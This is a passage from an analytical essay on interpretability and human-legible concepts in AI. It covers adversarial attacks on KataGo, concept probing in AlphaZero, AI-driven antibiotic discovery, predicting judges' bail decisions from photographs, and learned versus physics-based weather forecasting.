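Wang and colleagues' first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, while KataGo was behind under the computer rules. The attacker won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that did not search ahead, but lost to human amateurs. The researchers then wrote a simple rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against the version with this rule. The rule may have weakened KataGo slightly. In ordinary play without search, the version with the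 rule won 456 of 1,000 games against the version without it, a loss of about 30 Elo points if no games were drawn. The researchers describe the two versions as about equally strong.

The researchers next trained an attacker against the protected version, and it found a different weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attack won 97.3% of games against the original KataGo, which was using enough search to play well beyond the level of the best humans. With about 2,400 times as much search, which took over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

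The attack was also simple enough for a person to use. A Go expert on the research team studied the attacker's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The expert also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would almost guarantee a win for a human professional.

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original attacker soon won almost no games against the retrained program. After further training, the attacker won 47% of games again, though it needed more computing power to do so. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested later versions. One new attacker won 91% of games against the strongest network from the end of 2023 by repeatedly inducing it to give away two stones.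 Another used a ring attack to win 56% of games against a network from May 2024. A human expert could copy these attacks too.

These failures fit the shortcut argument well. KataGo may have learned signs of a safe group that work in the games it plays against itself but fail for a ring under attack. A human player would notice that the ring was running out of empty points, which is a basic concept of Go. However, none of these experiments included the same test for a program limited to such concepts. That program might have saved the ring but been far weaker in every other kind of game, so we cannot tell from these experiments how much strength a Go program would lose by using only concepts that people recognize.

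Changing the starting position can also show that a network depends on familiar patterns, even without a hostile opponent. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They report that it reaches 2750 Elo in standard chess but drops close to amateur level in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start. The rules for moving the pieces are almost unchanged, so a large part of the network's strength must depend on seeing positions like those in its training data.

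### The human concepts in AlphaZero

People could narrow the gap without restricting the engine if they learned the concepts behind its moves. The best-studied example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself and beat the previous generation of engines. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the result, and its search explores the more promising lines.

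*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) used *linear probes* to find out which of the network's concepts were already familiar to people. A linear probe is trained to predict the value of a human concept from a weighted sum of the activity in one layer of a network. If its predictions are accurate on new positions, that layer contains information about the concept in an accessible form. The concepts came from the handwritten evaluation in Stockfish 8 and from 116 further definitions, such as whether a player has both bishops. Most probes were trained on 100,000 positions from human games.

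AlphaZero had learned many of the concepts without ever seeing a human game. The researchers also tried to reproduce its judgement of a position from six of Stockfish's broad concepts at different points in training. Material and space became important after about 2,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility mostly from about 32,000. The relative values AlphaZero gave the pieces ended up close to those in beginners' books.

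The probes worked less well in the network's later layers. Accuracy usually rose quickly over the early layers and then levelled off or fell. Most of the patterns that another method found in the later layers remained unexplained. In the grandmaster-level network that Lomasov and colleagues studied, probes for concepts such as control of the centre were up to 85% accurate in early layers but only 50% to 65% accurate in deeper ones.

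The deeper layers may contain superhuman knowledge, but McGrath and colleagues also say that these layers may simply be choosing a move, and that the network may no longer need to keep the concepts in a readable form for that step. Probes are also limited because they show that information is present but not that the network uses it.

Some differences between the evaluations also come from how each engine searches. In each of the 12 positions where a probe most overestimated White's score compared with Stockfish, White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange. Stockfish's evaluation didn't need to account for the rest of the exchange because its search follows exchanges to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through one, so its network has to account for the remaining moves. A handwritten evaluation can therefore lack a concept because another part of the program handles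 it.

### Extracting concepts that people may lack

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts without starting from a list made by people. They began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. Such positions are likely to involve something AlphaZero learned late in training.

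For each position, they compared AlphaZero's chosen line of play with a worse line that its search had rejected. They represented a concept as a list of weights, v, on the network's internal activity, z. The weighted sum v·z had to be higher along the chosen line than along the rejected one at every step, or lower at every step if the plan was to avoid something. Of the lists that met this condition, they chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights, which tends to leave most weights at zero. They could then use v to find other positions where AlphaZero's choice followed the same pattern.

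This produced many candidates, including familiar ideas and patterns that applied to only one position. The researchers used two filters to remove them:

- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of a concept's positions. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. A useful concept should help more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
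- **Novelty.** They tried to rebuild each v from the main patterns of network activity in grandmasters' games, then from those in AlphaZero's own games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

About 1.7% of the original candidates passed both filters. The novelty filter is only a rough guide to what people know, because a grandmaster may understand an idea that seldom appears in recorded games. The filter also depends on AlphaZero's network representing human games well enough to show what is missing from them.

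A new chess idea can combine familiar ones. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, provoking Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the defence around Black's king, so a few moves later AlphaZero could give up its queen, worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop together worth six. Without that weakness, the sacrifice would have lost the game. Players have names for piece values, king safety and provoking a weakness, but they seldom combine them in this way.

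### Four grandmasters before and after study

Schut and colleagues tested whether four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, could learn such concepts. Each player first tried to find the best moves in a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

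| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The published table gives the fourth player a gain of 6 points, which would be right for 7 correct answers out of 16. Overall, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before study and 24 of 51 afterwards, an increase from 25% to 47%. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

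Every player improved, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. The study reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. If we treat the 13 concepts as separate observations, the reported results imply a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain would still be more than twice its standard error, but that leaves much less margin for flaws in the method. Each concept had only about four puzzles before study and four after, so an easier second set could produce an apparent gain when a player hadn't improved.

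The bigger weakness is that the grandmasters had no control group. The researchers did have a comparison when they taught concepts to the earlier version of AlphaZero, which they also trained on random positions. Studying any dozen of AlphaZero's surprising solutions might have encouraged the players to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they argue that players at this level already look for unobvious ideas. They call the study a proof of concept and recommend a larger one.

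The study also did not test whether the players still knew the concepts months later or won more games because of them. A player who learns to agree with AlphaZero may also learn some of its arbitrary preferences. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and compared the four networks' replies to a common opening. Two networks gave one defence a probability of about 90%, while the other two gave a similar probability to its main alternative. Experts consider the two defences equally good. Comparing separately trained networks could help distinguish general chess concepts from preferences that arise only in particular training runs.

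Even if the grandmasters really did improve, these patterns would only partly become recognized evidence. The grandmasters may have learned to see a pattern and accept it as relevant, but nobody named or defined it. Schut and colleagues later described some of the concepts, but warn that their descriptions may not fully capture them. A programmer could not add such a concept to a handwritten evaluation, and another player could learn it only by studying the same examples.

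### Putting the engine's ideas into words

Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, address this missing step, which scientists also need when they try to turn a model's pattern into a testable claim. They score a written explanation of a chess move by how well its idea applies to new positions. An explanation that fits only the original position scores low, even if it sounds plausible.

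Leading language models did surprisingly badly on this test, often describing obvious features of the board instead of ideas that worked elsewhere. Press and Golubev then introduced BinProp, a method that looks for properties present in the play after one move but absent after another. Like the method of Schut and colleagues, it learns from the contrast between a better and a worse continuation, but it produces an explanation in ordinary language. It needs no extra training of the language model. BinProp improved the score of every model tested and nearly tripled the average. It also found useful concepts in Go, draughts and shogi (Japanese chess) without further adjustment.

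This makes it more plausible that people could add some of an engine's unnamed patterns to the concepts they recognize. The score measures whether an explanation carries over to other positions, not whether a person can learn from it or how much playing strength the named ideas would recover. Measuring that strength would require building an evaluation from the old and new concepts and playing it against the network.

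## Scientific discovery: turning a model's pattern into a testable claim

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions learned some of its patterns from examples, without anyone naming them. Scientists usually need a name or description so that other researchers can test the claim in a new setting. Two research projects, one on antibiotics and one on judges, let a model use any pattern in its input and had people describe its findings afterwards. They applied the legibility constraint only to the results of the search.

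### How a graph neural network scores a molecule

Chemists have traditionally predicted what a molecule will do from *descriptors*, such as its weight or its number of rings, and *fingerprints*, which record the small structures it contains. A model built on these works from something close to a fixed list of features. *A Computational Workflow Integrating Explainable AI and Database Mining* reports that such models often fail on molecules with unfamiliar structures, the ones doctors most need as bacteria become resistant to existing drugs.

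A graph neural network works from the atoms and bonds instead:

1. Each atom gets a list of numbers describing basic facts, such as which element it is.
2. The network updates each atom's list using the lists of the atoms bonded to it. After three rounds, an atom's list can reflect everything within three bonds.
3. The network combines the lists of all the atoms into one list for the whole molecule.
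4. The last layers turn that list into a score, such as the estimated chance that the molecule stops bacteria from growing.

Training adjusts the calculations so that the scores match laboratory results. Nobody tells the network which groups of atoms matter.

To measure how much performance a model loses by using only descriptors, researchers would have to train both kinds of model on the same molecules and test their top choices in the same laboratory. Some models use both kinds of input. *Advances in deep learning for antimicrobial research* describes a network, MFAGCN, that takes three kinds of fingerprint as well as the molecular graph, much as some of the bird classifiers took both the named concepts and the whole image.

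### Halicin: a search without explanations

In *A deep learning approach to antibiotic discovery* (2020), Stokes, Yang and colleagues trained a graph network on 2,335 molecules whose effect on the growth of *E. coli* they had measured. They used it to score molecules from several chemical collections, including more than 107 million from one collection. According to *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance in Pediatrics*, the team chose candidates by score, chemical structure and availability. A molecule could be sent for laboratory testing without anyone explaining its score.

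The best-known result is halicin, a compound that chemists already knew as an enzyme inhibitor. It killed a wide range of bacteria and successfully treated mice infected with antibiotic-resistant *Acinetobacter baumannii*. Stokes and colleagues also tested 23 molecules from the collection of 107 million. Eight (35%) were active, and all eight were structurally distant from known antibiotics.

Researchers worked out how halicin kills bacteria only after the network had picked it. As *Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Discovery of Drugs* explains, halicin breaks down the difference in acidity across the bacterial membrane. This explains why the drug works, but not why the network gave it a high score. The network may have relied on some structure that tends to accompany antibacterial activity, without representing anything about membranes.

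Part of that structure may have been familiar. *Deep learning and generative methods in cheminformatics and chemical biology* notes that halicin has a nitro group (one nitrogen atom and two oxygen atoms) attached to a five-membered ring, as do the older antibiotics nitrofurantoin and metronidazole. But *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance* puts halicin's overall resemblance to known antibiotics at only about 0.21 on the Tanimoto scale, where 1 means that two molecules have identical fingerprints. A chemist ranking molecules by overall resemblance would have passed over halicin, while one looking for the nitro group might have found it, probably along with many inactive molecules.

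### Looking for the substructure behind a score

In 2024, Felix Wong and colleagues published an antibiotic search in *Nature* in which they sought explanations for their models' predictions. They first measured how 39,312 compounds affected bacteria and human cells. They then trained groups of graph neural networks on the results and used them to predict the antibacterial activity and toxicity of 12,076,365 other compounds. They wanted compounds the networks rated likely to kill bacteria and unlikely to harm human cells.

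For these molecules, the researchers looked for a *rationale*, a small connected part of the molecule that gets a high antibacterial score by itself. They used Monte Carlo tree search, which starts with the whole molecule and repeatedly cuts a piece from the edge, with the network scoring what is left after each cut. There are too many possible sequences of cuts to try them all, so the search concentrates on those that have kept the score high. If a molecule scores 0.8 and a ring with two attached atoms still scores 0.7 by itself, the researchers can propose that this fragment accounts for most of the prediction.

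Wong's team pursued compounds that shared a rationale, meaning the same high-scoring fragment. If several molecules contain that fragment but differ elsewhere, it defines a possible structural class, which chemists can test by making or buying more members. The team tested 283 compounds against *Staphylococcus aureus*, and a disproportionate share of the active ones belonged to classes defined by rationales. One class worked against two kinds of drug-resistant bacteria, methicillin-resistant *S. aureus* (MRSA) and vancomycin-resistant enterococci, and reduced MRSA infections in mice.

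A rationale is initially a claim about the network. A fragment cut out of a molecule may look unlike anything in the training data, so the network's score for it may be unreliable, just as networks trained on whole X-rays gave unreliable answers for masked ones. The evidence linking the fragment to antibacterial activity comes from the laboratory tests.

### What the filter may have discarded

Active compounds are concentrated in the explained classes, which is a good reason to use the filter when laboratory time is scarce. But this doesn't show how many active compounds the filter rejected. Suppose 1,000 molecules score highly, and 100 of them share a rationale with others. If half of those 100 are active and a fifth of the other 900 are, the filter raises the hit rate from 23% to 50% but discards 180 of the 230 active molecules.

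Whether that loss matters depends on how many molecules the laboratory can test. If it can test only 50, the filter would yield about 25 active molecules instead of 11 or 12. If it can test all 1,000, the filter would only reduce the number of active molecules found. Apart from the hit rate, Wong's team had another reason to prefer classes. Chemists can vary the members of a class to find out which parts are necessary and which cause side effects, so a class gives them more to work with than an isolated molecule.

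The filter probably also discards some kinds of active molecules more than others. A molecule that works only because of two groups at opposite ends may have no small connected part that scores highly. An unusual molecule may have a clear rationale that no other candidate shares. Requiring a shared rationale would exclude both, and the unusual molecule might be the first of a new class.

*Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance* calls the explained search a significant advance on black-box discoveries such as halicin. That is a fair description of what chemists learn from it, but the 35% hit rate of Stokes and colleagues shows that unexplained scores can also lead to active drugs. We can't compare that rate directly with results from Wong's team because the two groups used different bacteria, training data and selection rules. A direct comparison would test random samples of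 explained and unexplained molecules with equal scores.

More recent work has moved from choosing molecules to designing them. In 2025, researchers designed antibiotics with generative deep learning, in which a network proposes new molecules. Seven of the 24 compounds they synthesized showed selective antibacterial activity. The two leading compounds killed drug-resistant bacteria by distinct mechanisms and reduced infections in mice, one treating gonorrhoea and the other MRSA. Structural relatives of both also worked. The researchers had to run experiments on bacteria to establish how the two compounds killed them.

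### Predicting a judge's decision from a photograph

Chemists can test a model's unexplained score for a molecule by adding the molecule to a dish of bacteria, but an unexplained pattern in a photograph gives scientists much less to test. Ludwig and Mullainathan faced this problem in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024), when they studied how American judges decide whether to jail defendants before trial. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that a defendant will flee or be arrested again.

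They trained a network on 22,696 cases from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, to predict from a defendant's police photograph whether a judge would jail them, and tested it on 9,604 other cases. Its AUC was 0.625. A model that also used the charge, criminal record, age and gender reached 0.780, so the face alone provided about 45% of the full model's advantage over guessing, which has an AUC of 0.5. Measured by R², the share was 27%. Judges jailed 23.3% of the defendants in the test set, but the rate was 20.4 percentage points higher in the quarter with the highest face scores than in the quarter with the lowest. The rate differed by only 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes.

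The researchers checked whether the network had rediscovered things that psychologists already knew. They collected each defendant's age, gender, race and skin tone, and had people rate the faces for attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness. They also showed people pairs of defendants of the same gender, race and approximate age, and paid them to guess which one the judge had jailed. The guesses were right 51.4% of the time. All these measures together explained 22.3% of the variation in the network's predictions.

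The other 77.7% could have been error instead of undiscovered signal, so the researchers also compared how well each source predicted the judges' actual decisions.

| Evidence used | R² | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Known facial features | 0.016 | 0.586 |
| Network using the photograph | 0.033 | 0.625 |
| Both | 0.037 | 0.633 |

The first row leaves out people's guesses, which alone had an R² of only 0.0025. Restricting the prediction to known features lowered AUC by 0.039, nearly a third of the network's advantage over random guessing, and cut R² by about half. Some of that loss could come from noisy ratings of features that people do recognize. But most of the network's predictive power remained after the researchers controlled for everything they had measured, including the guesses. These figures are small in absolute terms, since even the network left about 97% of the variation in decisions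 unexplained.

### Synthetic faces and two new names

Highlighting the important pixels would not have helped much. When the researchers tried this with a network that estimated age, the saliency map highlighted almost the whole face, because nearly every part of a face changes with age. Comparing real photographs has a different problem, since any two people differ in many ways that have nothing to do with the judge.

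Ludwig and Mullainathan instead generated pairs of artificial faces that differed mainly in what the network responded to. They first trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on the photographs. One part of a GAN creates images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones, which helps the first part learn to produce realistic faces. They then changed an artificial face step by step in the direction that raised the predicted chance of jail, while keeping it within the range of faces the GAN could produce. Without that limit, the changes raised the prediction but no longer produced a realistic face. In one pair, the predicted chance rose from 13% to 41%.

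The researchers tried the method on age first, because they knew what the answer should be. People picked the older face in 97.8% of pairs, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour. For the jail predictions, 54 people each saw 50 pairs and got feedback on their guesses. They began close to chance and reached 67% after 30 pairs. When the researchers asked them to describe the difference, nearly 40% gave some version of how well-groomed the person looked.

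To find another feature, the researchers trained a new network on pairs of jailed and released defendants matched on grooming and skin tone, so that grooming could no longer predict the decision. People who looked at the new artificial faces consistently noticed that some were wider or puffier, which the researchers call "heavy-faced".

Participants with no stake in the theory described the faces, because the researchers might have projected their own ideas onto the images. Separate groups then rated real photographs for the named features, which tested whether the words described something the network used. Public defenders and legal aid staff, who know the courts well, had not recognized either feature as an influence on judges.

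### How much the new names explained

Judges jailed the best-groomed quarter of defendants 5.5 percentage points less often than the worst-groomed quarter, and the most heavy-faced quarter 7 points less often than the least heavy-faced. Both gaps are larger than the gap between defendants facing violent and non-violent charges. Both features still predicted release after the researchers controlled for demographics and the known facial features.

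However, the named features explained rather little of the network's predictions. Grooming alone explained 2.5% of the variation, and adding it to all the known features raised the share explained from 22.3% to 23.6%. Ludwig and Mullainathan stress that the two new features together explain far more than all the other known variables apart from gender. That is a weak comparison, because gender alone explained 19.5% and everything else they had measured added less than 3 points. Two people rating the same face for grooming also agreed only weakly, with a correlation of 0.14. The researchers averaged about 11 ratings per test photograph, but the remaining noise probably hides part of the feature's effect.

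A model restricted to named features would therefore still lose much of the network's signal after this exercise. The method can be repeated, but each round requires matching defendants on one more feature, and the researchers don't know how many rounds are possible. The method also can't produce a concept that people don't already have. Participants could say "well-groomed" because they already knew what it meant, but they wouldn't have invented the concept of probability however many faces they saw.

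### A predicted decision is not a justified one

Like the knee-grading model, this network scores better if it reproduces the mistakes of the people whose decisions it predicts. A court that used the face score as advice would be advising judges to follow their own habits, so the score is useful only as evidence about the judges.

Judges might be using faces as a rough guide to real risk. Ludwig and Mullainathan tested this with a rough calculation. A one-point rise in a defendant's predicted risk of rearrest was associated with a 0.61-point rise in the chance of jail, and a one-point rise in the face score with a 0.70-point rise. If judges responded to faces only because faces indicate risk, a one-point rise in the face score should be associated with a rise of about 1.14 points (0.70/0.61) in rearrests. Among released defendants, the rise was only 0.61 points.

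Nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. The overall figure would reach 1.14 only if the link between face and rearrest were nearly five times as strong among them as among the released defendants. The researchers consider that implausible and tentatively conclude that the face score mostly reflects judicial error. Rearrest is an imperfect measure, since police may also react to how people look.

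They also ran an experiment in which participants played the judge, using criminal records and randomly altered photographs. Participants chose jail more often when the altered face looked less groomed or less heavy. This is reasonable evidence that appearance can influence such decisions, but the participants were not judges, and it would take another study to establish what causes real judges' decisions.

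### Restricting the search or restricting what to accept

In both projects, a model found a signal, people put it into words, and researchers tested the description on separate evidence. Wong's team used new laboratory tests. Ludwig and Mullainathan also set aside 19,009 cases until the journal had accepted their paper, because researchers who try many models can end up fitting them to the test data. Their main findings held in these cases. The knee-pain network also found a signal, but nobody could name the features it used, so there was no description to test.

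A concept bottleneck limits a model to a listed set of concepts, so people can't use it to discover a feature that isn't on the list. The two discovery projects restricted only which findings people would accept. They would lose a valid feature only if people couldn't describe or confirm it. A shortcut could still enter the search, but it should fail a later test. The rule in the halicin search was even looser, because researchers accepted molecules that killed bacteria whether or not anyone could explain their scores.

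In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, the philosopher Eamon Duede (2022) defends this division of labour using an older distinction between the *context of discovery*, in which scientists come up with ideas, and the *context of justification*, in which they give reasons for believing them. An idea is no less true because it came from a dream or an unreadable network, but scientists need to justify it by means that don't depend on where it came from.

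His clearest example is about mathematical knots, which are closed loops tangled in space. Mathematicians who suspected a link between a knot's geometry and its signature, a number calculated from algebra, trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They checked which inputs affected its error most, narrowed the search to three measurements, and combined these into a new quantity, the "natural slope". Their first conjecture failed on specially constructed knots, but they corrected it and proved a theorem. The proof does not mention the network, so a reader can check it without knowing about the network.

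In Duede's other example, a network predicted where earthquake aftershocks would occur with an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the best existing theory. The researchers compared the network's forecasts with known physical quantities and found three that explained nearly all the variation in the forecasts. Geophysicists had already named and defined these quantities but had not considered them relevant to aftershocks. The theory therefore did worse mostly because it left out quantities that people could already name, and a model restricted to a fuller list of such quantities might have predicted nearly as well as the network.

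Identifying the three knot measurements could count as interpreting the network, but Duede replies that it only saved time. The inputs were already named quantities, and the mathematicians could have found the important ones by trying different combinations. This reply is weaker for photographs, where the inputs are pixels and no search through them would have revealed "well-groomed".

### Where opacity still matters in a search

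Some philosophers divide the context of discovery further, separating having an idea from deciding to pursue it. Duede mentions this view and argues that a network's accuracy is enough to guide that decision. But a shortcut can inflate that accuracy. A team that trusted the network that predicted beer drinking from knee X-rays might spend years looking for an effect of beer on knees. Later tests should keep science from accepting the false claim, but the team would still have lost that time.

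A search can also miss active molecules, and these mistakes never reach the stage of justification because nobody tests the molecules it passes over. Stokes and colleagues tested 23 of the 107 million molecules in the large collection, or fewer than one in four million. Laboratory tests could identify a false positive among the 23, but an active molecule with a low score stayed in the database untested. If a network has learned to undervalue a whole kind of molecule, checking only its top choices will never reveal this. This is a reason to test some low-scoring molecules, but not to give up opaque searches, since chemists could not have tested all 107 million molecules anyway and older methods miss candidates too.

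The division protects better against shortcuts when the final test is more independent. A proof is independent of the network that suggested the theorem, and a lab test on bacteria is nearly as independent. The cases that Ludwig and Mullainathan set aside for testing came from the same county as their training data, so a pattern that reflects only local judges' habits could pass that test and fail elsewhere. Because the feature has a name, researchers in another state can at least test it by rating defendants' grooming without the original network.

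Duede limits his argument to models that help people find ideas. When a doctor acts on a network's diagnosis, the diagnosis is itself the claim that needs support, and the doctor often has no time to test it separately before treatment. Duede also counts deep-learning predictions of protein structures as claims that need support, because scientists treat the predicted structure as a finding.

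## Weather forecasting: written physics against learned patterns

Meteorologists can check a five-day forecast after five days, far sooner than anyone can check a five-year cancer-risk score. They also have a physical theory of the atmosphere, so they can compare forecasts calculated from written equations with forecasts from neural networks trained on past weather, and they get new results every day.

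### Two ways to calculate a forecast

Both methods usually start from an *analysis*, an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces its analysis by combining observations from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with a recent short-range forecast (ECMWF, *From observations to forecasts*, 2026).

A *numerical model* divides the atmosphere into cells and uses equations for motion, heat and moisture to calculate each cell's state a few minutes later. It then repeats the calculation from the new state. ECMWF's numerical model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), has cells about 9 kilometres wide, 137 vertical levels and steps of 450 seconds (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026, *WP-MIP*), so a ten-day forecast takes 1,920 steps.

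A *learned model* uses a neural network in place of the equations. The network is given the state of the atmosphere at one moment, and training adjusts its internal numbers until its output matches the state some hours later. Most developers train on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of the weather over past decades. ECMWF's learned model, the AIFS, forecasts six hours at a time, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps.

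In most of the earlier cases, the constraint limited which features a model could use. In weather forecasting, numerical and learned models both work with named quantities such as temperature, wind and pressure, and the constraint limits which relations between those quantities a model can use. A numerical model can use only relations that someone has written down, while a learned model can use any relation that improved its forecasts in training. The closest parallel is chess, where both of Stockfish's evaluations had the same information about the board.

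Numerical models also contain approximations not derived from physical laws. A 9-kilometre cell is too coarse to represent a small cloud or a single tree, so the model uses simplified formulas with adjustable numbers. Haiden (2026), in *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS*, gives the example of a number that controls how readily trees release water. People recognize the process, but modellers choose the number's value partly because it makes the forecasts more accurate.

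Learned models also depend on written physics. ERA5 comes from an older version of the IFS, and the AIFS starts each forecast from the IFS analysis. Comparing the AIFS with the IFS therefore measures what is lost by using written equations to step the weather forward, not what is lost by using physics at all. ECMWF is also testing AI-DOP, which forecasts directly from observations.

### Everyday accuracy

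GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, was an early success for learned models. *GraphCast* (2022) reports that the model significantly outperformed the most accurate single-forecast operational systems on 90% of 1,380 targets. The model produced a ten-day global forecast in under a minute.

ECMWF has run the AIFS, its learned model, alongside the physics-based IFS since February 2025. *Forecast performance 2025*, ECMWF's own evaluation by Haiden and Chevallier, reports that the AIFS had errors 5% to 15% lower than the IFS for most variables at medium range. Its rain forecasts were about 10% better, which is equivalent to between half a day and a day of extra warning. It also predicted the positions of tropical cyclones more accurately, but it made the storms too weak, and its intensity errors were generally larger.

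In Haiden's evaluation, the AIFS was 10% to 15% better than the IFS at forecasting temperature near the ground. The IFS has improved by about 1% a year on this measure, so the gap equals at least a decade of normal progress. When five-day forecasts were compared with weather station readings, the AIFS was worse in mountainous areas.

Some of the physics model's shortfall in accuracy comes from poor tuning rather than from missing patterns that people haven't named. Germany's numerical model beats ECMWF's IFS on temperature up to four days ahead, which Haiden attributes mostly to the German model's method of adapting parameters. ECMWF also found a substantial improvement when it tested retuned parameters, and it plans to adopt them in 2027.

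### A shortcut that produced false rain

Soon after the AIFS entered service, it began forecasting blobs of rain far from any real weather system. ECMWF (2026) traces this "rain pox" to an upgrade of the IFS that changed the soil-moisture values the AIFS starts from. The network had learned an unphysical relation between soil moisture and rainfall, which did no obvious harm until the upgrade changed its inputs.

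ECMWF corrected the starting values and retrained the network with less weight on soil moisture. This encouraged the network to learn the dominant relation, in which rain wets the soil, and slightly improved its scores. Wrong soil moisture could also harm a numerical model's forecast, but the model's developers could look up the equation responsible.

A later upgrade also caused problems, because the new analysis made the AIFS's forecasts worse. ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* describes how developers responded by retraining the model on five months of prototype data. Mixing these data with older data worked better than a final round of training on the new data alone.

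### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Average scores are a poor measure of how well a model forecasts rare events, for which warnings matter most. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026, preprint 2025), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues tested three learned models on weather beyond the local range of their training data. They found the most extreme values in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for each calendar month at every land location outside Antarctica, then collected every value from 2018 or 2020 that broke one of these records. In 2020 alone there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though one heatwave can produce many records at neighbouring locations.

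One study compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, a single high-resolution run of the IFS. Over all of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three learned models predicted wind better. But for record-breaking weather, HRES had smaller errors at nearly every lead time from half a day to ten days. Its advantage was largest for short-range forecasts and shrank beyond five days.

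The learned models forecast too few records. When a record occurred, their forecasts were generally too cool for heat, too warm for cold and too weak for wind. These errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if the forecasts for each location had a soft upper limit. HRES also tended to underestimate heat and wind records, but by far less.

Zhang and colleagues explain this as a failure of extrapolation. Training corrects a network's errors only on the weather in its training data, so many networks can fit the past equally well and still disagree about hotter conditions. The equations in a numerical model apply in the same way whether or not the weather breaks a record. However, weather that breaks a local record may resemble weather elsewhere in a global model's training data. The researchers mention that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented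 rain in 2024 well, possibly for this reason.

### Whether averaging explains the errors

Each of the three learned models produces a single forecast. GraphCast was trained to minimize squared error, which pushes its forecast towards the average of the possible outcomes. Pangu-Weather and FuXi were trained to minimize absolute error, which pushes theirs towards the median and can also mute extremes. Suppose the temperature is equally likely to reach 36, 38, 40 or 42 °C, and the local record is 41 °C. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 39 °C, which is below the record and 3 degrees too low if the temperature reaches 42 °C. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the record* that even an ideal forecast of the average can fall further short as researchers select more extreme outcomes. The growing bias is therefore weak evidence that the models fail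 to extrapolate.

Averaging alone does not explain why HRES had smaller errors. In the same example, a forecast picked at random from the four outcomes has an average squared error of 14 on the days that reach 42 °C, compared with 9 for the forecast of 39 °C. If HRES were only a random pick from the same possibilities, it should have done worse on records, so it must have had another advantage, such as better information, a tendency towards extremes or a favourable choice of reference data.

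How the models compare on temperature records depends heavily on the reference data. Zhang and colleagues scored the main learned models against ERA5 but scored HRES against its own starting fields. They also tested operational versions of two learned models against those starting fields, and HRES still did better. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid, using the same reference for every model. In two-day forecasts of heat and cold records, all three learned models had smaller errors than HRES when the reference was ERA5, but HRES was best when the reference was its own starting fields. For wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either reference, so the original finding is more robust for wind.

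In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the effect of averaging by converting each model's forecasts into probabilities with the same statistical method. The forecasts from GraphCast and FuXi then contained the most information about extremes in most settings, including at record thresholds. However, they fitted the conversion to the same data they used for scoring, so the result doesn't show how well anyone could have used that information at the time.

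### Learned models that forecast a range of outcomes

Newer learned models produce an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts covering the range of possible weather. In June 2026, Dumé's *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* reported that Zhang's team suspected these models would have similar trouble with record-breaking weather. Two studies published that October found otherwise, at least for temperature.

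*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two learned ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with the IFS ensemble over land in 2022. It also tests a corrected version of the IFS ensemble, in which a short formula adjusts the average and spread of the forecasts at each location. For forecasts three days ahead, the table gives the error of the full range of forecast temperatures and the error of the forecast probability of a heat record. The last column covers lead times from half a day to five days.

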